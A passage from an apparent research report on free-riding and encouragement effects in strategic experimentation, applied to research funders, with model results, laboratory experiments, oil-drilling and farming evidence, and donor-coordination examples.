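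A player working alone cannot stop checking the options that look worse, because an unlucky run of results might have hidden a good one. Its total regret after *t* rounds therefore grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of *t*. The logarithm grows slowly, doubling between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, but it never stops growing. Jung and colleagues prove that an observer who sees another player's choices and results can keep its total regret below a fixed limit forever. The explorer has to sample every option often enough to compare them, and the observer can use those samples without having to take them itself.

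The observer may not need to see the results. If the explorer's average loss per round becomes negligible, the observer can learn enough from how often the explorer chooses each option. For research funders, a public list of grants could be almost as informative as the grantees' reports.

This does not extend easily to funders who value different things. Jung and colleagues show that when the reward from an option depends on who chooses it, the observer has to know both the other players' results and what they value. Those players, taken together, must also be similar enough to the observer for their results to apply.

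The explorer in these results follows its own rule whether or not anyone is watching, so Jung and colleagues measure the temptation to free-ride but do not predict how much exploration would take place. But a funder that knows others are watching its grants may choose them partly to influence what the others believe.

### When funders see grants but not results

Renault and colleagues study this possibility in their December 2025 paper. Two funders move in turn, and each sees the other's choices but not the results. A funder that succeeds knows the agenda is good and keeps supporting it. So when one funder continues, the other can't tell whether it has succeeded or is still searching. A funder whose grant has failed can therefore continue in the hope that the other will take this as a sign of success and make a grant too.

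In the earlier example, two funders decide six months apart, and each grant has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough if the agenda is good. With public results, they would stop making grants once the probability they assign to the agenda being good fell below 0.106. If both start at 0.115, the first funder makes one grant. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.094 and neither funder makes another.

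If the results are private and the funders still plan to stop after one failure, the second funder would treat a second grant from the first as proof of success and make a grant itself. This gives the first funder a reason to bluff by making a second grant after a failure. At a belief of 0.094, the information from one grant is worth less than the grant costs. But the first funder would get information from two grants for the cost of one, because its own grant would induce the other. That is worth the cost at any belief above 0.075, which Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cut-off. The first funder would therefore not keep to the plan of stopping after one failure.

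The first funder cannot always continue after a failure either. If it did, the second funder would learn nothing from seeing it continue and would not respond with a grant. Renault and colleagues prove that in cases like this one the funders must randomise, sometimes continuing after a failure and sometimes stopping.

More generally, they find that funders make at least as many grants when results are private as when they are public. The revised version of the paper, *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, by Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), bounds the number of grants in equilibria where funders do not randomise and each takes the other's stopping as a sign of failure. If no grant succeeds, the total is between two fewer than the number that is best for the funders jointly and twice that number. If the two funders in the example started with a belief of 0.25, they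 would make between seven and fourteen grants in any equilibrium of this kind, compared with five when results are public and seven under the joint plan. For some parameter values, though, no such equilibrium exists.

Some of these extra grants duplicate each other. In one equilibrium, each funder keeps making grants until it has had enough failures of its own to give up. While both continue, neither learns anything from the other, and each does most of the search by itself. Secrecy keeps them from giving up too early, but partly by making them repeat each other's failures.

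Keeping results secret can also discourage a trial. If one funder has made several grants and is about to stop unless it has succeeded, the other can soon tell how all those grants turned out by seeing whether the first funder stops. This gives the other funder good reason to wait, especially if the first has made many grants.

These results depend on funders being able to communicate only through their grants. A funder with a success often has nothing to lose by announcing it. Heidhues, Rady and Strack allow such announcements in a nearly identical model and, as Renault and colleagues report, found that two players can reach the jointly best amount of exploration if both are optimistic enough at the start. The players do this by delaying their announcements, because a player who does not yet know that the other has failed stays more hopeful and keeps exploring.

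### When one funder knows more at the start

Funders can also differ in what they know before any trial begins. Dong (2016), in *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information*, adds this difference to the two-player exponential model. One player starts with a private, imperfect signal about the risky option and so is either more optimistic or more pessimistic than the other. After that, both players see every action and result.

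As time passes without a breakthrough, the public evidence gets worse. An optimistic informed funder still continues at full effort. A pessimistic one sometimes imitates it and sometimes gives up, and giving up reveals that its signal was bad. The longer the informed funder continues, the more likely the uninformed funder thinks it is that the signal was good. This can outweigh the lack of a breakthrough, so that the uninformed funder explores more and more as the public evidence gets worse.

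The pessimistic funder imitates to keep the uninformed funder exploring. As its own belief falls, each unit of exploration is worth less to it, so it will keep imitating only if the uninformed funder explores more in return. The uninformed funder's effort therefore has to rise over time. Dong calls this mutual encouragement. It can last until the pessimistic funder's belief reaches the cooperative cut-off, which is 0.0625 for two funders under the figures used earlier for the exponential model, compared with 0.10 for a lone funder.

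This equilibrium exists only if the private signal is informative enough and the informed player is likely enough to be pessimistic. When the signal is precise enough, Dong finds that the two players together do better on average if only one sees it than if both do. The pessimistic and the uninformed player both gain. The optimistic player is worse off, because the other explores less than it would if it knew about the good signal. But the optimistic player is already fairly sure that the option is good, so it has little left to learn from the other's trials.

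A specialist foundation that keeps funding an agenda through several bad years might therefore persuade a generalist foundation to join. Joining would be rational for the generalist even though the specialist might be bluffing.

### When funders differ in skill

Differences in skill have a larger effect on who explores than on how much exploration takes place. In the 2019 model by Das and colleagues, the amount of exploration is the same in every Markov perfect equilibrium, so a more capable player does not create an encouragement effect.

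Differences in skill make it easier to divide the work. When the players are equally good, there is no equilibrium in which each explores above its own cut-off and stops below it. Das and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists if the players differ enough in skill, and that it then gives higher total welfare than any other. The less capable player gives up first and the more capable one continues alone. A funder with expert staff can therefore continue an agenda after others leave, without the complicated rotation that equally capable funders need.

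### When one side's good news is the other's bad news

So far, the funders have all been testing the same agenda, or agendas that are either all good or all bad. In *Negatively Correlated Bandits* (Klein and Rady, 2008), two players test opposed hypotheses, exactly one of which is right. Their example is two drug companies looking for the cause of a disease, where one suspects a virus and the other a bacterium. A breakthrough for one company proves the other wrong. If only one company explores and finds nothing, the other becomes more optimistic about its own hypothesis. If both explore and neither finds anything, the evidence cancels out and their beliefs do not change.

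The outcome depends on the stakes, measured by the ratio of the return on a correct hypothesis to the safe return, *g*/*s*. Klein and Rady call the stakes low if this ratio is below (2*r* + *λ*)/(*r* + *λ*), high if it is at least 2, and intermediate otherwise. With a discount rate *r* of 0.1 and a success rate *λ* of 0.2, the low-stakes threshold is 1.33.

At low stakes there is no free-riding problem. If the ratio is 1.2, a lone company would explore only if it gave its own hypothesis at least a 62.5% chance. A virus company that starts at 70% explores until its belief drops to 62.5%. The bacterium hypothesis then has a 37.5% chance, which is too low for the other company to start. The two never explore at the same belief, so neither can wait for the other, and each does what a joint owner of both companies would want.

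At high stakes, each company explores only when the expected return today from testing its own hypothesis is at least the safe return. If the ratio is 4, that requires a belief of at least 25%. Both companies explore while the chance of a virus is between 25% and 75%, and outside that range only the more optimistic one does. A lone company would explore until its belief fell to 10%, so each company free-rides on the other. But the two hypotheses cannot both be unlikely, so at least one company is always exploring. Klein and Rady prove that at intermediate and high stakes the players learn the truth in every Markov perfect equilibrium. Free-riding can slow the search at high stakes, but, unlike in the exponential model, it never ends the search early.

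Two assumptions in Klein and Rady's model limit how far this applies to research funding. The first is that the two hypotheses cannot both be wrong. If they could, every funder could become pessimistic at once and the search could stop too soon. The second is that each player stays with one hypothesis permanently. A real funder whose hypothesis failed could switch to the one that succeeded, which would make waiting more attractive.

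### When each find makes the next one possible

In Li's model, exploration creates new options, whereas in all the models above it only reveals how good a fixed set of options is. Players extend a shared line of technologies step by step. The quality of each new technology is that of the previous one plus a random change, which can be positive or negative. At any time, a player can use the best technology anyone has found so far or spend resources on extending the line. Li has in mind research joint ventures, open-source software and academic collaboration.

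A series of bad steps leaves the latest technology well below the best one, and players stop exploring when this gap becomes too large. Li proves that in every Markov perfect equilibrium, at least one member of a group keeps exploring past the gap at which a lone player would stop, because a few good steps would bring the others back to help advance the technology.

Li also proves that no player free-rides all the time, even though exploring by itself brings no payoff. A player who had never explored would gain by exploring briefly once all the others had stopped, because a small improvement would lead them to resume.

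Encouragement can overcome free-riding as the group grows, which Li contrasts with the earlier bandit models. This requires patient players and what Li calls increasing returns to cooperation. In Li's model, these arise when the expected value of a technology rises with its distance along the line. Adding players then makes better technologies reachable sooner, which gives everyone more reason to explore. If either condition fails, free-riding outweighs encouragement once the group is large enough. Each additional member then leads the others to cut back so much that total exploration falls and nobody's payoff improves.

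In the favourable case, returns to cooperation are increasing and the players' joint payoff becomes infinite at a finite number of players. Encouragement overcomes free-riding only as the group approaches that number. An infinite payoff is a strong assumption, because no research agenda has unlimited value. Li's other results are easier to apply, because the encouragement effect and the absence of permanent free-riders hold in every Markov perfect equilibrium of the model.

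The table compares each change with the exponential model, in which all results are public and a breakthrough is conclusive.

| Assumption | Effect on exploration | Research-funding analogue |
|---|---|---|
| News is gradual, or a success is not conclusive | Rises beyond what a lone funder would do, but stays below the joint optimum | Promising papers that leave experts unsure |
| The same, but funders do not mind waiting | No encouragement; the group stops where a lone funder would | An endowment with no deadline |
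| One funder only watches | Falls, because the observer runs no trials | A foundation that adopts agendas after others have tested them |
| Funders see grants but not results | The same or higher, sometimes above the joint optimum, with some duplication | Public grant lists and unpublished failures |
| One funder has better private information | Can rise, even as public evidence gets worse | A specialist foundation that a generalist follows |
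| Funders differ in skill | The amount is the same in every equilibrium; dividing the work is easier | One funder with expert staff |
| Funders back opposed hypotheses | Efficient at low stakes; at higher stakes, never ends before the truth is known | Rival theories of what causes a disease |
| Each find makes the next one possible | Rises; overcomes free-riding only if funders are patient and returns to cooperation increase | Shared software, datasets and methods |

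## Do people and firms free-ride on exploration in practice?

A funder that drops an agenda after another funder's grants have failed may be learning from those failures rather than free-riding. In the five-funder example, a lone funder stops when its belief reaches 0.10. If the other funder's failures lower its belief from 0.15 to 0.09, it stops just as it would after its own failures. If it stops at 0.15 because the other funder might pay for the next trial, it is free-riding. The two cases look alike in a list of grants, so to tell them apart, a study has to compare people who have the same evidence but differ in how much they can expect to learn from others.

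### Laboratory tests of the exponential model

This comparison is possible in a laboratory because the experimenter controls the evidence. Hoelzemann and Klein ran their experiment in Sydney in 2017 with 100 students, in groups of two or three. Each student had a safe button, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky button, which was equally likely to be good or bad. A good risky button paid 2,500 points at random moments, about once per 100 seconds of use. Each group played six games, which ended at random times, after two minutes on average. The students received cash for one of the six games.

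All students could see which button the others were using and what it paid. In half of the groups, the linked ones, the risky button was either good for every member or bad for every member, so a neighbour's results were as informative as a student's own. In the unlinked groups, the computer set the risky button's quality separately for each student, so a neighbour's results gave no information about the student's own button.

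Students in linked groups explored less, but this could have happened without free-riding, because a linked group gathers bad news two or three times as fast and should become pessimistic sooner. Hoelzemann and Klein used Bayes' rule to calculate what each student should have believed at each moment, then compared linked and unlinked students at the same beliefs. With these payoffs, a lone player should explore until the belief falls to 0.23. In any Markov perfect equilibrium of the linked game, at least one member should not be exploring when the belief is between 0.23 and about 0.35. In that range, linked students explored about 51% of the time and unlinked students about 78%.

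| | Linked pairs | Unlinked pairs | Linked threes | Unlinked threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring, all beliefs | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| At beliefs where exploring is best whatever others do | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| At beliefs where theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one explorer | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Changes of button per player per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
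| Average payoff, in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The students also learned from each other. Linked students earned more, although for pairs the difference was only marginally significant. Eye-tracking showed that they spent much more of their time looking at their neighbours' results than unlinked students did. Hoelzemann and Klein found that the drop in exploration was statistically significant in five of the six games. The exception was a game in which one player had a success after nine seconds.

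The second row of the table is harder to reconcile with the theory. When the belief is still high, a student gains by exploring whatever the others do, yet linked students explored less than unlinked ones there too. For pairs, the gap was 22 percentage points at high beliefs and 27 points in the range where theory predicts free-riding. For groups of three, it was 30 points at high beliefs and 27 in the predicted range. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that the students meant to free-ride but misjudged when to start. They found statistical support for strategic timing in pairs but not in threes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people explore less when others can supply the information, but weaker evidence that they do so at the beliefs where free-riding benefits them.

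The students seemed to take turns exploring. If each member of a linked pair had explored 59% of the time independently of the other, exactly one of them would have been exploring about 48% of the time. Exactly one was actually exploring 63% of the time, so they tended to avoid exploring at the same moment. This behavior is closer to the turn-taking equilibria of Keller and colleagues than to the best equilibrium available to players who respond to past conduct, in which everyone explores until the belief reaches 0.23 and then stops. Hoelzemann and Klein had expected the students to settle on that simpler pattern and were puzzled that they didn't.

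The experiments are more consistent on the direction of the free-rider effect than on its size, or on whether people explore too much or too little overall. Two of the games lasted long enough for beliefs to fall below 0.23, where the theory says nobody should explore in either kind of group. Unlinked students still explored between 66% and 76% of the time there, and linked students between 33% and 51%. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, reports a similar result from an experiment by Kwon (2020), in which groups kept exploring at more pessimistic beliefs than the theory predicts and produced more information than individuals did. But Hudja and Woods found that people playing the exponential game alone tended to explore less than they should.

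The students also had little to lose from free-riding. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that a pair playing a Markov perfect equilibrium would expect to earn only about 1.5% less than a pair maximising its joint payoff. The students could not talk to each other, and each could use only one button at a time, which ruled out the equilibrium in which each player splits a budget between buttons.

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016), in *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, used a simpler game with two players and two periods. Both players knew which of them gave up less by exploring and so ought to go first. *Be My Guinea Pig*, a 2008 working paper on the experiment, reports that when only one player explored in the first period, it was the expected one at least 96% of the time. The 2016 paper finds a significant strategic effect, but also that players explored too little for reasons unrelated to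 strategy, including error. Hoelzemann and Klein add that the players did not know the odds that the risky option was good, so some may have avoided it because they disliked unknown odds.

### When a success pays everyone

In all of these games, a player who found a good option earned money only from using it. Brütt instead paid both members of a pair for a success, whoever achieved it. This gives players a second reason to hold back, because each would like the other to bear the cost of a success that benefits both.

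In the experiment, 384 students played 30 rounds online in late 2020. In each round, a pair could invest in a project at two stages. The project was equally likely to be good or bad, and a breakthrough paid each of them €13. In two versions of the experiment, the pair worked on the same project, but they could see each other's first-stage investment in only one of these versions.

Theory predicts more free-riding when partners can see each other's contributions. A student who sees that the partner tried hard without success becomes more pessimistic and contributes less at the second stage. A student who expects this has a reason to try less hard at first, to keep the partner hopeful. Brütt calculated that, in equilibrium, students would contribute 34% of the maximum at the first stage if contributions were hidden and 10% if they were visible. To maximise their joint payoff, they would contribute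 100%.

They actually put in 61% when contributions were hidden and 71% when they were visible. This difference was the opposite of the one predicted, though only marginally significant. The students tried hard at the first stage even though they understood the game. When partners had tried harder without success, students became more pessimistic and then contributed less, and they expected their partners to do the same.

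Brütt attributes this to students leading by example and setting a norm of high effort. The evidence is indirect. Contributions varied less when they were visible, and students responded to high contributions by contributing more in later rounds. In two further versions, the partners worked on separate projects, and first-stage contributions were 50% when hidden and 57% when visible, close to the predicted 47% and 50%. This supports the idea that working together mattered.

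Brütt's results are compatible with Hoelzemann and Klein's because the two experiments reward participants differently. In Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, participants could profit only from their own use of an option, and they left some of the exploring to others. Brütt's pairs shared the reward and worked on the same project, and they mostly did not free-ride, although they still fell well short of the joint optimum at the first stage.

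### Oil companies waiting for their neighbours' wells

Oil exploration provides the closest field test. An exploratory well costs millions of dollars, and its result is evidence about the ground nearby, which often belongs to another company. That company cannot lose its own oil by waiting, so it has a reason to let its neighbour drill first.

Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 leases off Texas and Louisiana that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979. A company lost its lease if it did not begin exploring within five years. Drilling a well took about three months and cost around $1.5 million in 1972 dollars. Only half of the explored tracts produced revenue.

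Hendricks and Porter describe the situation as a war of attrition, a game in which each player would rather the other gave in first, but waiting hurts both. Suppose two companies own neighbouring tracts that are each worth drilling, but not by much, and each would like to see the other's result first. If both always waited, each would do better to drill immediately, and if one were sure to drill, the other would wait. In the equilibrium they consider most realistic, each company drills with a small probability in every quarter until the last one. Using rough figures for costs and revenues, they put that probability at about 5%, which leaves a 15% chance that neither company drills until the final quarter. In that case both drill at the same time, and neither learns from the other.

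The model therefore predicts a rush to drill at the end of the lease, and the data show one. The share of undrilled tracts where companies began drilling fell for about three years, rose slowly, and then jumped to its peak in the twentieth and last quarter. In areas where the government had sold more than 20 tracts in the same year, companies drilled 32% of the tracts in the first year, 15% of those remaining in the third and 30% of those remaining in the fifth. Across the whole sample, companies never drilled about 24% of the tracts, although they had paid millions of dollars for many of them.

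A late rush to drill does not by itself prove that companies were waiting for their neighbours' results, because people often leave things until a deadline. Hendricks and Porter offer some further evidence that they were. Oil and gas prices barely moved for most of the period, so companies had little reason to wait for better ones. Early in a lease, the best predictor of drilling was the owner's bid for the tract, but later it was what other companies had found nearby. Companies also tended to delay less where one of them held most of the leases, as the theory predicts, since a company with many tracts gains more from its own well.

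Companies may have coordinated in areas with few tracts. In about 65% of the areas with ten or fewer tracts, drilling ended before the final year. But these areas averaged only about three tracts, so drilling would often have ended early by chance.

Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, went further and estimated the cost of waiting. The data cover every exploration well in the northern part of the British North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The government licensed the seabed in blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres. Well results stayed confidential for around five years, but companies could still learn something from leaks, trading data and watching what their neighbours did next.

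Hodgson's data separate learning from waiting better than Hendricks and Porter's. Companies learned from each other's wells, since a success made other companies more likely to drill nearby and a failure made them less likely to. These responses were between a fifth and a half as strong as companies' responses to their own wells, presumably because companies did not always hear about each other's results. From this difference, Hodgson estimates that companies behaved as if they saw 64% of their neighbours' results before those results were published.

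Companies were also less likely to explore a block when others held more of the blocks around it, and they explored less after the government licensed nearby blocks to other companies. A new neighbour has not yet drilled anything, so it offers only the prospect of results to learn from. However, Hodgson did not have data on which blocks each company had applied for. A company may have held more licences in places where it already expected to find oil, which could explain part of the pattern.

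To quantify the loss, Hodgson estimated a model of how companies decide where and when to drill, then used it to simulate the industry under different conditions.

| Simulation | Exploration wells by 1990 | Blocks developed | Surplus, in billions of 2015 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies respond to each other as they did | 1,554 | 34 | 42 |
| Companies see every result at once but do not change how they decide | 1,574 | 39 | 52 |
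| Companies have no reason to wait for others | 1,675 | 56 | 65 |
| Companies share results and maximise their joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 82 |

Without a reason to wait, companies would have explored about a year and a half sooner, and the surplus (revenue minus the costs of exploring and producing) would have been 52% higher. They would have drilled only 8% more wells, so most of the gain would have come from finding and developing oil fields sooner. If the companies had acted jointly, they would have drilled about 42% more wells than they did acting separately.

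The 52% figure comes from a simulation in which Hodgson removed the reason to wait by having each company believe that no other company would ever drill again and that no hidden results would ever come out. These beliefs were consistently wrong, because the other companies did keep drilling. No policy could produce this outcome, so the figure measures how strong the incentive to wait was rather than what a government could gain. It also depends on modelling choices. An earlier version of *Information externalities, free riding, and optimal exploration in the UK oil industry*, from 2019, put the delay at about one year and the gain at 31%.

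Hodgson's simulations are less clear on whether publishing results sooner would help. It would prevent companies from drilling where others had already found nothing, but it would also make waiting more attractive. In one simulation, companies see every result immediately and adjust their behaviour, and the surplus, discounted to 1964, is about 12% lower than under the actual rules. In another, the government abolishes the confidentiality period, and the surplus is 28% higher. Extending the period from five years to seven and a half would also have raised the surplus, according to Hodgson, because companies would have waited less.

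Hodgson also cites two studies of hydraulic fracturing, in which companies pump fluid into rock to release oil or gas. The companies were uncertain about which fluid mixture would work best, rather than where to drill. Steck (2018) found a significant free-rider effect, while Covert (2015) found that companies did not actively experiment with the mixture at all. A company that explores too little may therefore be free-riding, or it may be undervaluing what it could learn.

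### Farmers trying new crops

A new seed variety may do better than the old one or ruin a season, and farmers can watch how it does in their neighbours' fields. In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) used a national survey that followed rural Indian households around 1970, when high-yielding seeds were spreading. The new seeds became more profitable as farmers and their neighbours gained experience with them, so farmers were learning from one another. Foster and Rosenzweig also estimated that farmers did not fully take into account how much their own planting benefited the rest of the village. This is the free-rider problem, but the estimate relies on a model of how farmers make decisions.

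Bandiera and Rasul (2006), in *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, asked farmers how many of their family and friends had begun to grow sunflowers, a new crop in the area. Farmers who knew a few adopters were more likely to grow sunflowers than farmers who knew none, but among farmers who knew many, the likelihood fell as the number rose. One explanation is that a few adopters show that the crop is worth trying, while many adopters give a farmer reason to wait and learn from their results. Farmers who were already well informed responded less to what others did, which also suggests that farmers were responding to the information adopters provided.

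If people only learned from others, they would not normally become less likely to adopt the crop as more of their friends adopted it, unless the friends' results were bad. The falling part of the curve is therefore the evidence for free-riding. But friends often have similar land, incomes and contact with whoever is promoting the crop, and a survey cannot fully separate these influences from the effect of the friends' choices.

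### Drug companies and research grants

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how drug developers respond when a competitor abandons a project. A competitor's exit gives the remaining companies a reason to continue, because it leaves them more of the market, but it also suggests that the approach doesn't work. The second effect was stronger, and companies became more than twice as likely to end their own projects when the failed drug had targeted the same disease with the same technology.

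Krieger's result is strong evidence that research organisations learn from each other's failures, but it is not evidence of free-riding. A single owner of all the projects would also respond to a failure, often by closing similar projects. To show free-riding, a study would have to find companies putting off their own trials because a competitor was about to report results.

Research grants add a complication because one funder's grant can replace another's money as well as inform its decisions. In *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016) found that when federal funding for a science field at an American university rose, funding from charities, companies and state governments tended to rise too. On average, federal grants seem to have attracted other funders rather than displaced them. The other funders may have learned from the federal government's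 choice, or successful departments may have attracted money from everyone, although the study used statistical methods intended to reduce this second problem. Most of the money went to established fields, so the result provides little evidence about who pays for the first test of an unproven agenda.

### Which settings are most like research funding?

The North Sea is the case most similar to research funding in how information spreads. In both, a fairly small number of organisations run expensive trials, see where the others are working, and learn only some of the results. As in the exponential model, one company's success takes nothing away from its neighbour. But an oil licence has deadlines, whereas a foundation with an endowment can put off a decision indefinitely. If the rush at the end of the American leases shows that a deadline eventually forces companies to act, foundations without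 one might wait longer.

Oil companies also keep the profits from their own blocks, whereas funders with a shared goal are more like Brütt's pairs, who explored far more than the theory predicted, and even more when they could see each other's contributions. But those pairs were students risking a few euros over a few minutes, and a foundation that leaves a research agenda to another funder can spend the money on another cause it values.

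The other settings differ more from research funding. The students in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment saw every result at once, while a research grant may take years to produce anything. Farmers are often learning how to grow a crop as well as whether it is worth growing, and a bad choice can cost them a season's income. Drug developers carry out research, but they compete for the same customers.

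None of these studies followed research funders as they decided who would go first. The equivalent of Hodgson's test would be to see whether foundations cut grants to an agenda after another foundation announces a programme on it, but before that programme produces results. If they did, a researcher would still have to establish whether the foundations were waiting for information or had concluded that the work no longer needed their money.

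## Would funders who share a goal still wait for one another?

The exponential model assumes selfish funders. Funders who share a goal have another reason to run the first trial, because a breakthrough would also help the others. Whether they still wait depends on how much each values the others' results compared with its own.

### Giving weight to other funders' payoffs

Let *α* be the weight a funder gives to every other funder's payoff. A selfish funder has an *α* of 0, and a funder that does not mind whose programme produces a result has an *α* of 1. Keller and colleagues cover only selfish funders and full cooperation, so the formula for the cases in between is this report's extension of their model.

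Suppose that one of *N* funders is exploring while the others stay with the safe option. A breakthrough would raise every funder's yearly payoff from *s* to *g*. The explorer counts its own gain in full and each of the other *N* − 1 gains at the weight *α*, so a breakthrough is worth *M*(*g* − *s*) a year to it, where

*M* = 1 + *α*(*N* − 1)

At the belief where the explorer gives up, the slope of its payoff is zero, as it was for a selfish funder, and the benefit of exploring is *Mp*(*g* − *s*)/*μ*. Only the explorer forgoes the safe return, so the cost is still *s* − *gp*. Setting the two equal gives

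*s* − *gp* = *Mp*(*g* − *s*)/*μ*

and solving for *p* gives the cut-off:

*p* = *μs* / [(*μ* + *M*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*]

This is the single-player cut-off when *α* is 0 and the cooperative cut-off when *α* is 1. Dividing *μ* by *M* in the single-player formula gives the same result, so caring about others has the same effect on the stopping point as being more patient. In the five-funder example, a funder with an *α* of 0.5 has an *M* of 3 and stops where a selfish funder with a third of its discount rate would. If the funders take a finite number of turns, whoever runs the last trial faces the same choice, so the group also stops at this cut-off.

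| Weight on each other funder (*α*) | Belief at which exploration ends | Funder-years of exploration | Chance of discovering a good agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 5.5 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 8.0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 9.7 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.029 | 12.0 | 91% |

Partial concern for others, with an *α* of 0.5, recovers about two thirds of the 6.5 funder-years that selfish funders lose.

The formula fixes when exploration stops, not how fast it proceeds. If *α* is 1, all five funders have the same objective, and none can improve on the joint plan of exploring at full intensity. If it is lower, each still has some reason to let the others do the work. When all of them behave alike, the reasoning used for selfish funders gives the share of its budget that each explores with:

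*k*(*p*) = *M*[*W*(*p*) − *s*] / [(*N* − *M*)(*s* − *gp*)]

Here *W* is the earlier payoff formula with *μ*/*M* in place of *μ*. With an *α* of 0.5, each funder puts 74% of its budget into the agenda at a belief of 0.15, where a selfish funder would put in 3%. The share falls to 18% at a belief of 0.10 and to less than 2% at 0.06, whereas the joint plan requires 100% at all three beliefs. Such funders would fund the agenda heavily at first, then almost stop while it was still worth testing.

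### A shared prize is not a shared goal

Funders can all benefit from a success and still have an *α* of 0. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) models several people working on one project of uncertain value. Success benefits all of them, but each bears the burden of their own effort, and nobody sees how hard the others try. They free-ride and procrastinate. Their effort dwindles but never stops while the project remains unfinished, and the expected delay grows with the number of people. Deadlines help, but closer monitoring may not.

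These collaborators count only their own benefit from a success, while a funder with an *α* of 1 would count the benefit to everyone. Brütt's student pairs also shared a prize, and they tried much harder than selfish players should have, so people may care somewhat about their partners or about contributing fairly in such a task.

A failed trial can also make the next one more attractive, if the funders know that one of a few approaches must work. *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect* (von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen, 2017) studies two players who search in turn for a prize that benefits both. As an invented example, suppose that exactly one of four approaches works, a solution is worth $10 million to each of two funders, and each funder can run one test for $3 million. The first test has a one in four chance of success, so its direct value to the funder paying for it is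 $2.5 million, less than the test costs. If it fails, the second test has a one in three chance of success and is worth $3.3 million to the second funder, which will therefore run it. The first funder can expect this, so it gains $2 million on average by going first, because it also benefits if the second test succeeds.

This encouragement effect occurs even between selfish players. In theory, it is strongest when players care about each other's payoffs and sometimes make mistakes. The version of the model with both features also best fitted the 13,952 decisions that von Essen and colleagues collected in the laboratory. Participants explored more than they contributed in a game with equivalent payoffs but no search. But the result depends on players knowing that a solution is on the list. With an untested research agenda, a failure usually makes it less likely that anyone will succeed.

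### Why funders with similar aims might still hold back

The weight *α* depends mostly on what other funders would do with their money. If two foundations agreed about everything, it would not matter which of them paid for a trial, because the other would spend what it saved on something both valued equally. But most foundations have particular interests. Lightcone Commons, a platform where philanthropic funders split the cost of projects they all want, contrasts funders with investors on its website, *The commons without the tragedy*. Investors want to be first because early money buys the most equity, but in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last", because a funder that lets others pay has more left for what it alone cares about.

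Exploring can harm a funder without affecting the shared goal. A failed grant may embarrass the foundation that made it, and Lightcone Commons complains that funders often police their grantees' reputations because they care more about good publicity than about results. Suppose a foundation considers the damage to its reputation from backing an unproven agenda as bad as losing half the established agenda's yield. Even with an *α* of 1, it would then stop exploring after 9.9 funder-years instead of 12.0. It would stop at about the same point with an *α* of 0.5 and no concern for its reputation.

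The staff time needed to evaluate a new agenda can also lead foundations to wait. The first foundation to consider the agenda has to find reviewers and learn enough to judge the work, and later ones can rely on much of what it found. The desire for credit could encourage a foundation to go first if it expects praise for discovering an agenda, or to wait if it expects the praise to go to whoever funds the eventual success.

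Foundations with the same aim may also disagree about the evidence. A foundation that thinks a rival approach to the same disease is probably useless will put little value on results from a foundation that supports that approach, so its *α* will be low. But a foundation that declines to test an agenda because it thinks the agenda is hopeless is not free-riding.

### Waiting to learn and waiting for someone else to pay

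The remark about wanting to be last is about free-riding on money, in which a funder already values a project and hopes that somebody else will pay for it. The bandit models instead describe free-riding on information, in which a funder does not yet know whether an agenda is worth funding and hopes that somebody else will find out.

Suppose two foundations are considering two projects that cost $1 million each. One is a researcher training course with a long record of good results. It is worth $1.5 million to each foundation, so either would pay for it alone, but each would rather the other did. They have nothing to learn by waiting. They can fund the course by agreeing to pay $500,000 each.

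The other project is a pilot study of an untested agenda, with a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, each foundation can redirect its budget and gain $6 million, so the pilot is worth $600,000 to each foundation and $1.2 million to the two together. A rule that divides a project's cost among those already willing to fund it alone would work for the course but not for the pilot, because neither foundation is willing to fund the pilot alone. Each would have to promise to contribute provided the other did too, and they would have to agree before the result came in, because after that a foundation that had not paid would have no selfish reason to.

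A subsidy for whoever goes first could get the pilot started, and both foundations would learn from it. For the course, the same subsidy would pay a foundation to do something it was already willing to do.

The two motives also lead to different behaviour after another foundation makes a grant. A funder that was waiting for someone else to pay will stay away once the project has enough money. A funder that was waiting to learn will hold back until the results arrive, then start funding the agenda if the results are good. Grant records from the years after a trial could therefore help distinguish the two motives.

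### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell recommends charities to donors. In its *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*, Karnofsky (2014) imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she can leave the gap to him and support something else, and Bob can do the same to her. So each has a reason to hide their plans and try to outwait the other. Karnofsky prefers that they be honest about their plans and pay half each.

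GiveWell had to decide when Good Ventures, a foundation that followed its advice, should announce its grants. Good Ventures expected to give slightly more than all GiveWell's individual donors combined. If it waited until the end of the year, it could top up each charity to the amount GiveWell thought best. But then an individual's gift to one charity would only lead Good Ventures to give that charity less and another more, and individuals would have a reason to wait too. GiveWell and Good Ventures therefore settled the grants before the main giving season. GiveWell also decided not to publish frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, though it would announce when a charity seemed sure to reach its maximum.

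In a harder case, a donor told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor, who accepted GiveWell's analysis but had slightly different values, preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the gift into account, it would have recommended that other donors give $1 million less, and the gift would have added nothing to SCI's total of $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals, so that the donor would not regret having been honest.

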